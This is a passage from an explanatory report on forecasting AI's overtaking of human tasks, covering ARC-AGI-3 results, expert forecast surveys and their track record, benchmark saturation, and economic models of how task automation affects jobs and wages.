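A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline fairly demanding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

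That result depends on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Faisal reports similar gaps for GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3% and 100%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (49.8% and 97.5%). The best model in the standard setup is Claude Fable 5.2, with 81.2%.

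ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. But the adapter score is a better measure of whether humans still outperform AI, because the people in the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the human-superior set compares people with the best AI available.

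People are still cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. At those rates, the same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts, including bonuses, which is many times the number of games in the test.

ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra general AI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general AI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. ARC-AGI-4, which the organisers plan to launch in early 2027, will require inventing new ideas. This may no longer fit Chollet's criterion, because doing so isn't obviously easy for ordinary people. If the designers have to turn to tasks that people also find hard, that would suggest that puzzles easy for people and hard for AI are running out, at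 least on a screen.

### How a flat line can mislead

Near-zero scores can rise quickly, so they can be misleading evidence that general AI is far away. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and five years later the best ordinary language models still scored around 5%, although developers had made them vastly larger. When Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, they argued that progress towards general AI had stalled and needed new ideas. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1.

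Chollet and Knoop's argument was half right. Ordinary language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026, so making them larger was not enough, and reasoning models were the kind of new idea the two had asked for. But the flat line would have been a very poor forecast for AI as a whole, because it described only one kind of system and developers could build another.

ARC-AGI-3 repeated the pattern within months. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. Between those dates, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster checking these figures in May would have seen no progress. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup.

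On the log-odds scale, the July score already looks like a large advance. If we treat the scores as success rates, which is only roughly right because the test also counts actions, the rise from 0.51% to 7.78% is a gain of 2.8, and the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% is a gain of 3.0. On a percentage chart, the first rise is barely visible and the second looks like a sudden leap. The log-odds scale would not have helped in May, when the scores were flat on both scales. A test that is far too hard gives the same score to a weak system and a much better one, so an observer can't see the improvement.

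The low scores also understated what the models of the time could do. OpenAI found that two settings, which retain the model's reasoning and compress long histories, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. Zeng and colleagues built software that has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan. With this software, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games, without any change to the models.

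That 99% is somewhat inflated, because Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game with a score below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score. Developers can also study the public games while they build their software. Even so, the models had far more ability in the summer of 2026 than the official scores showed, and part of the later jump in scores came from learning how to use that ability.

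### Why the remaining tasks are not a random sample

The rate at which people have lost tasks to AI predicts future losses only if the remaining tasks resemble the ones already lost. They usually don't, because AI tends to take over the easier ones first. Suppose people do better than AI at 1,000 tasks. For half of them, AI has a 50% chance each year of overtaking people, and for the other half the chance is 5%. In the first year people lose about 275 tasks, or 27.5% of the set. After five years, about 400 tasks would be left, compared with the 200 predicted by the first year's rate. Nearly all of them would be from the half with the 5% chance. People would lose only about 8% of their remaining tasks in the fifth year, even though AI's chance of overtaking them at any given task never changed.

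The opposite error can arise when designers keep only the questions that a current model fails. Suppose a model always fails 600 of a designer's 1,000 questions and gets each of the other 400 right half the time. If the designer tests the model once on each question and keeps those it fails, about 800 remain. When the designer retests the same model on these, it will get about 100 right, or 12.5%. On a chart this would look like progress from zero, though the model is unchanged.

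Beyond these statistical effects, the remaining tasks can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that they are a harder kind of task. They depend on feedback that arrives late or never, on knowledge nobody has written down, or on noticing a problem nobody has mentioned. If so, progress should slow as developers run out of tasks that a computer can check. METR's judgment tests and Fable's failure to notice that its own website was dull both fit this interpretation.

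On the second reading, humans still hold these tasks mainly because developers have put less effort into them. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this. Once developers worked on it, the best scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in well under a year, even though it had looked like a test of something AI fundamentally lacked. ARC-AGI-2 didn't require enormous models. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, compared with the 24% that won the previous year's contest on a different set of puzzles. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered the two ARC contests, and few tasks in ordinary jobs attract close to that much effort.

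However, ARC-AGI tasks are unusually easy to learn from. A computer scores each attempt immediately, and a developer can run thousands of attempts overnight. The loss of the human lead on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows how quickly AI can catch up on neglected tasks with quick feedback, but it is weak evidence about tasks where feedback takes a year. The two readings may also differ less than they seem. If a developer could train an AI's judgment by waiting to see how thousands of research projects turned out, the AI could learn the task, but only with a great deal of time and money.

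The two readings make different predictions about some tasks. Operating design software is commercially valuable, and people can judge the result within minutes, so AI should catch up soon on either reading. Scoring philosophical arguments has little commercial value and no answer key, so slow progress on it would fit both readings. The most informative tasks are those that developers badly want to automate but can't easily check, such as designing evaluations or choosing research projects. AI's rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year suggests that such tasks are not out of reach, though one step on a verbal scale is too little to estimate how fast AI is improving at them.

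### Running short of tasks that AI fails

Test designers need tasks that AI fails in order to measure how good it is. By early 2026, METR's tasks had nearly stopped serving this purpose because Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of them. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that this left it unclear whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress during those months was real or a statistical artefact.

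New tasks are expensive, mostly because of the human baselines. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and had two specialists attempt each one, the baselines would take 3,200 hours of work. At $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000, not counting task design, and some of the specialists would fail. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* writes that designing new tasks at scale is hard, especially when they need long human baselines, and that the existing, incomplete set already took several researcher-years.

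ARC Prize's baseline was much cheaper because anyone could take part and the games are short. One session for each of its 500 testers would have cost about $57,500 plus bonuses. But AI has improved fastest on short tasks with clear answers, so the cheapest tests tend to stop being useful soonest. A long test can also take so many months to build that new models have mastered it by the time it is ready.

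Some evaluators have turned to other kinds of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model had reached the top of the company's tests for one safety threshold. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Such a survey is quick and covers the messy parts of a job, but it measures the opinions of people whose employer wants to release the model.

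Unsolved mathematical problems are another source of hard tasks, and they need no human baseline because nobody has solved them. For the same reason, they can't show whether humans have lost their lead on any task. Each problem can also be used only once, because its solution may end up in the training data of later models.

Designers could therefore run out of tests that AI fails while people still do many things better. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and researchers can test only 300 of them, mostly short ones with clear answers. AI does better than people on all 300, but people are still better at 200 of the other 700. The list of tests that AI fails is then empty, even though people are better at a fifth of all tasks.

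The same problem affects Chollet's criterion. If nobody can point to a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, there may be none left, or there may be many that nobody has tested. Most parents can easily plan a child's summer, for example, but a fair test of that task would need real families, several weeks and someone to judge whether the children had a good time.

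## Forecasts made task by task and how they turned out

Researchers have been predicting when AI will be able to do particular tasks for ten years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 people who had published at two leading conferences gave dates for 32 tasks. AI Impacts asked about the same tasks in 2022. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), covered 39 tasks and had 2,778 respondents.

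A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave three dates or three probabilities for each task they saw, and the usual summary is the year by which they gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible.

### Ten of the tasks, scored

The table scores ten tasks as of December 2026. The dates for 2016 and 2022 are the medians Alexander lists in the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. The tasks are not a random sample, and three are mathematical.

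| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | When AI did it | Against the earliest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | On time |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms such as sorting | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | On time |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Late |
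| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 | 25 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, read generously | 40 years early |
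| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked (2050 in the 2023 survey) | 2026 | 24 years early |
| Write a novel good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 2032 | Probably not yet | Not due |

Several of these verdicts depend on how one reads the wording. "Feasible" is the hardest word to apply, because outsiders can't see what a lab could have done if it had tried. The table follows Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and counted only what developers had shown in public. This can make AI progress look slower than it was. For example, a large lab could perhaps have mastered Angry Birds years ago but worked on other things instead.

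Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that AI had not yet managed Angry Birds or laundry, so both tasks were already later than forecast. They disagreed about only one of the 32 tasks, the history essay. Alexander thought ChatGPT could write one that would get high marks, and Levermore didn't.

For the Putnam contest, this report uses AI's success at harder work in place of results on the exam itself. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do both should match the best undergraduates on the Putnam.

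It is less clear whether AI has done the two research tasks. The theorem task requires AI to come up with the statements as well as the proofs, but people chose the famous problems that AI has solved. The open-problem task rules out further human input, and an Anthropic mathematician announced the Riemann proof, so a strict judge might wait for a case with no human guidance. Even if that took another five years, the 2050 forecast would be about two decades too late.

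The computer game task is the hardest to judge. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. But those games are small grid puzzles, and the survey specified a randomly chosen game, which could be a difficult one.

AI achieved six of the ten tasks on time or early and was late on two. The early misses look far larger than the late ones, partly because a forecast of 2020 can be at most six years late by now, while a forecast of 2066 can be forty years early. The three mathematical tasks also count as one surprise, because the same advances made AI able to do them all.

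### A good overall pace and a poor order

The 2016 respondents predicted the total number of tasks well. Levermore estimates that they expected AI to be able to do about nine of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and counts ten that it could do. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if AI could do the task by then, 0 if it couldn't), was 0.21. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every task would score 0.25.

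Levermore calls this fairly accurate, but it is little evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would fall to AI. Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that actually fell, would have scored 0.215. Doing so would have required knowing that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for forecasting the overall pace. They also had some idea of which tasks were more likely to fall, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks.

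The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, all earlier than the survey's median forecasts. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. They predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had in effect done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and did five tasks that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to do the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

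Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They would say "about six years" whenever they were asked about a problem that seems hard but not impossible. The evidence is that the median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half as much as if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents forecast the history essay correctly partly because the survey took place seven years before AI could write one.

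Forecasters who extrapolate from the shrinking list of tasks humans still do better need to know the order in which tasks will leave it, not just the pace, because the end date depends on the last ones. On this record, AI researchers are poor at predicting which tasks those will be.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts also asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, in another version of the question, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concerned feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

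| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date forecast for all tasks. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent.

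Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not tasks, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. Those asked about occupations had also just given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

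That last difference suggests a simple but untested explanation. Suppose AI takes over nine of a job's ten tasks by 2040 and the tenth in 2090. The correct answer to both questions is then 2090, but someone picturing a typical task will answer 2040 or earlier, while someone who has just been asked for the case that will take longest to automate will answer 2090.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year put the same milestone 34 years away.

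The 69-year gap therefore shows that AI researchers don't derive their date for jobs from their dates for tasks. It doesn't estimate how long jobs will outlast tasks, because the definitions rule out such an interval. The dates for single tasks don't seem to determine the date for all tasks either. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 shared tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for every task moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to do every task better than people by 2047, but not to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until 2050.

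When respondents guessed which occupations would be automated last, the category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. AI has since advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in almost any other field. The guesses could still prove right, because an occupation involves more than solving its hardest problems.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

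A newer forecast uses a more specific standard than "every task". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. For the April and May 2026 poll, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If all eight of O*NET's tasks for travel agents count as non-physical, AI would have to beat that professional on all of them, since seven out of eight is only 88%.

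The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. On the same assumption, the experts are 75% sure it will come by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century, their overall even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The 2050 and 2047 dates are often quoted, slightly wrongly, as the dates by which the panel thinks general AI is as likely as not.

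No one can score those dates yet, but the same poll included a forecast that is easier to check. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest software task AI could do with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the poll closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same tendency to underestimate progress in 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. A panel that underestimates progress on this year's benchmarks could still be right that the last tasks will take decades, so these misses are only a modest reason to move the 2050 date earlier.

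### Ten tasks in a bet and ten in a blog post

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

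- **Ordinary adults' tasks:** follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventions, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts' tasks:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **Tasks at the human limit:** write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays, make Nobel-quality discoveries, and turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

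The bet is still open, with 13 months left. The proof-checking task looks close to settled in Brundage's favour, since the Riemann proof was written in Lean, though the agreed test is 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields. The literary tasks look much harder. In August, Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor.

Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks and still win the bet. If AI fails at books and screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight of the others, including the Nobel-quality discovery and the bug-free code. Even if it had an independent 90% chance at each, its chance of succeeding at all eight would be 43%. Early in 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning (Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Developments in mathematics have since favored him, but because he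 needs eight tasks out of ten, the result depends mostly on those where progress is hardest to judge.

Planned Obsolescence offers a shorter test, now nearly complete. In January 2026 it listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance, which implies about five successes. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and it had proved publishable theorems, although several readers doubted that it could write the paper. Those are four successes, compared with about three expected by then at an even pace. Planned Obsolescence concludes that tasks were falling 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but that it was still unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and planning a wedding was far off. It also notes that most tasks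 on the list are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### When AI would match superforecasters

ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. It allows a cleaner test because its forecast of when AI will match superforecasters came from a trend line. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and extending that trend gave parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, narrowed the date to November 2026.

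The update also projected that AI would match superforecasters in June on questions drawn from statistical series and in August on questions from prediction markets. The test has only these two kinds of questions, so if AI matched superforecasters on both by August, it would be unlikely to take until November to match them overall. Dates projected from such trend lines are accurate to within several months at best.

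In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

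A contest on Metaculus avoids the problem because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, their lead was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. Together, the two tests suggest that the projection was right to within a few months. It was more accurate than the superforecasters' median forecast in February, which was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

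Parity with humans applies only to the kind of question on these tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### When to extrapolate

The success on ForecastBench fits Erdil's (2025) argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI already does to some extent. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to imagine a better version of the AI they know. Frey and Osborne made this mistake in 2013 when they assumed that programmers would have to spell out every rule. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming or mathematics.

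For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power to run and train a system like the brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Developers have so far used at most about 10³⁰ operations, and evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude between these two figures. If developers' total use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

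The scored forecasts support the warning about extrapolation better than the alternative. In 2016 AI had no record of proving publishable theorems, and the date researchers forecast for that was decades too late. But AI couldn't write a decent history essay in 2016 either, and the same researchers were right about that task. Extrapolation has also failed where a trend existed. Todd's figures for the end of 2026, which assumed the trend would continue, were too low because progress sped up.

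Erdil's approach better predicts the order in which AI overtakes people at different tasks. Like Moravec's paradox, it implies that AI should overtake people sooner at scientific reasoning than at perception and movement. The 2023 survey respondents expected the reverse in one case, predicting that a robot would be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but the mathematics came first. Erdil's approach deserves only partial credit for this, because AI's mathematics scores were already climbing steeply when Erdil wrote.

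However, the approach gives no dates for particular tasks. An estimate of the brain's computing power would not have helped Anson Ho decide whether AI would be able to write his articles in 2028 or 2032. It also would not help a travel agency that wants to know when AI will be able to look after a family stranded by a cancelled flight.

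## Why losing tasks differs from losing jobs

The forecasting argument's fourth premise is that a shrinking set of tasks humans do better than AI predicts something important, such as the automation of jobs or faster economic growth. Economists have several models of how tasks relate to jobs, wages and growth, and in most of them the connection is loose. A job can lose most of its tasks to AI and still need a person, who may earn more or less than before.

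### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits the output of a whole job when the other tasks become cheap. Suppose AI takes over a share s of a job's hours at no cost, and a person still has to do the rest. Output per worker can then rise to at most

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level, because each unit of output still needs 1 − s of the human time it used to take.

| Share of hours AI takes over | Human time left from 40 hours of work | Maximum output per worker |
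|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 hours | 1× |
| 60% | 16 hours | 2.5× |
| 90% | 4 hours | 10× |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 100× |

Most of the gain in output per worker comes from automating the last few tasks. When AI takes over the first 90% of the hours, output per worker rises to 10 times its original level. When it takes over the next 9%, output per worker rises to 100 times its original level. Output per worker would therefore change only modestly for a long time, even if AI took over hours at a steady pace.

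Since s is a share of hours, calculating it from a count of tasks can give the wrong ceiling. If AI cut the time massage therapists spend on exposed tasks to zero, their output would rise by at most 19%, based on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' estimates of hours. A count of tasks would put the ceiling at 79%.

Real gains should fall short of the ceiling, because AI costs money and people have to spend time checking its work. The ceiling also doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs. If AI takes over 90% of the hours at an agency with ten travel agents, the agency can sell ten times as many trips with the same staff, or the same number with one agent. If lower prices bring in three times as many customers, the agency needs three agents.

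Bottlenecks can also move. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mostly by thinking up questions. If Claude became better at that, the quality of an episode would depend more on whether the host understands the answers and asks good follow-up questions. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's February essay that people often don't know what the next bottleneck is until they reach it. So forecasters who treat a job as "just doing Y" and predict when AI can do Y will tend to give dates that are too early.

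The economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to the whole economy and calls bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his comparison with computing. The computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

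How tightly weak links hold back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ below 1, which makes every kind of work essential. Suppose AI supplied unlimited amounts of the work that now earns a share s of all income, while the amount of other work stayed the same. Their production function then implies that total output would grow by a factor of

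(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If s is 50%, output doubles when σ is 0.5 but rises by only 19% when σ is 0.2. The 19% figure matches an example from Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula leaves out any gain from office workers moving into work that still needs people, so the full effect could be larger.

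### Linked steps and O-ring automation

AI's unreliability can also keep a person in a job. If a mistake in any of a tour's fifty steps can ruin it, and AI gets each step right 99% of the time, only about 60% of tours (0.99⁵⁰) succeed. The agency doesn't know in advance which tours contain a mistake, so someone has to check them all.

Some work is less vulnerable to mistakes. With ten times as many steps of the same kind, the success rate would drop from 60% to less than 1%, but on the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, AI succeeded only slightly less often when tasks were ten times as long. In many office tasks, AI evidently makes mistakes that don't matter much or that it can correct along the way.

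For work that does resemble a chain, economists use Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat or a cook who follows most of a recipe.

In an O-ring job, better machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose AI does 49 of the tour's fifty steps and a person does the last one. If AI is 99% reliable on each of its steps, improving the person's reliability from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a faultless tour by 5.5 percentage points. If AI is 99.9% reliable, the same improvement adds 8.6 points, because AI errors spoil fewer of the tours in which the person does the last step correctly.

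Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. In an invented example, a worker has nine hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Splitting the time evenly gives an output of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 4.

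| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output | Value of a little extra human time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 81 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 144 | 16 |
| 3 | None | 64 | 0 |

The machine does all three tasks better than the worker did at the start. Even so, the firm does best by keeping the worker on one of them, because a worker who spends all nine hours on it reaches quality 9. Whether a task belongs in the human-superior set can therefore depend on what else the person has to do that day. A test that gave people three hours per task would suggest that AI had taken over the whole job.

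Partial automation also raises the value of an extra hour of the worker's time here, from 9 to 16 or 18. If the machine keeps improving, that value rises to nearly 81 as the machine's quality approaches 9. Once the machine's quality passes 9, the firm automates the last task too, and the worker's value in this job falls to zero. Pay could therefore peak shortly before the job disappears.

Firms may also adopt AI in jumps. In the example, automating one task adds 54 to output and automating a second adds another 63. If each machine costs 57, buying one loses 3, but buying two gains 3. A firm could ignore AI while AI's quality rose steadily, then automate two tasks at once.

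Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement for jobs of this kind because they add up tasks as if each were separate. The size of the effect depends on how much the remaining work improves when workers have more time for it. A surgeon may do better with an extra hour to plan an operation, but a cashier would give the same change even with twice as long per customer.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks or the routine ones

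Pay can move in opposite directions in two occupations that lose similar tasks. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares what happened to the two occupations, adjusting hourly pay for inflation.

| Occupation | Main tasks computers took over | Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | Workers, 1980 to 2018 |
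|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Basic bookkeeping, which was routine for them | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and computing prices, which was expert work for them | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |

They explain this by assuming that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. Accounting clerks were left with the harder work of solving problems and reconciling complicated accounts. Fewer people could do that, so pay rose. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking, which most people can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

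The same task can be routine in one job and expert in another. Proofreading, for example, is routine for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI coding tools to affect senior and junior programmers differently for this reason. For senior programmers, the tools take over routine code and leave the design work, which should raise their pay. For junior programmers, writing working code was the expert part of the job, so their pay should fall, though more people may enter the field.

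To test the theory, the two economists compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, treating rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of expert work. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, its wages rose by 18%. Employment in occupations with rising expertise tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

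Vocabulary is an indirect measure, since plain words can describe difficult work such as calming a frightened patient. What happened to the clerks may also have other causes. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done, and the boom in online shopping probably helped inventory clerks by creating more warehouse work. But a pattern across 303 occupations is harder to attribute to such causes than two examples are.

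The share of tasks lost is therefore not enough for a forecaster to predict even whether wages will rise or fall. The self-employed bookkeeper who lost six quick, low-paid tasks resembles the accounting clerks. If AI instead took over tax and loan advice and left the bookkeeper to sort receipts, the job would become more like that of the inventory clerks.

### Comparative advantage

People can keep working even if AI is better at every task. A worker, human or AI, has an absolute advantage at a task if they do more of it per hour than another worker. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it than the other worker would. Suppose a travel agency has one AI server and one person, and each can prepare quotes or resolve complaints.

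| | Quotes per hour | Complaints resolved per hour | Quotes given up per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Person | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The server has an absolute advantage at both tasks, but the person has a comparative advantage at complaints. The agency has to resolve 20 complaints over ten hours. If the server does everything, it spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on complaints and prices 400 quotes in the remaining time. If the person resolves the complaints, the server can price 600, so the agency gains 200 quotes by employing someone who is worse at both tasks.

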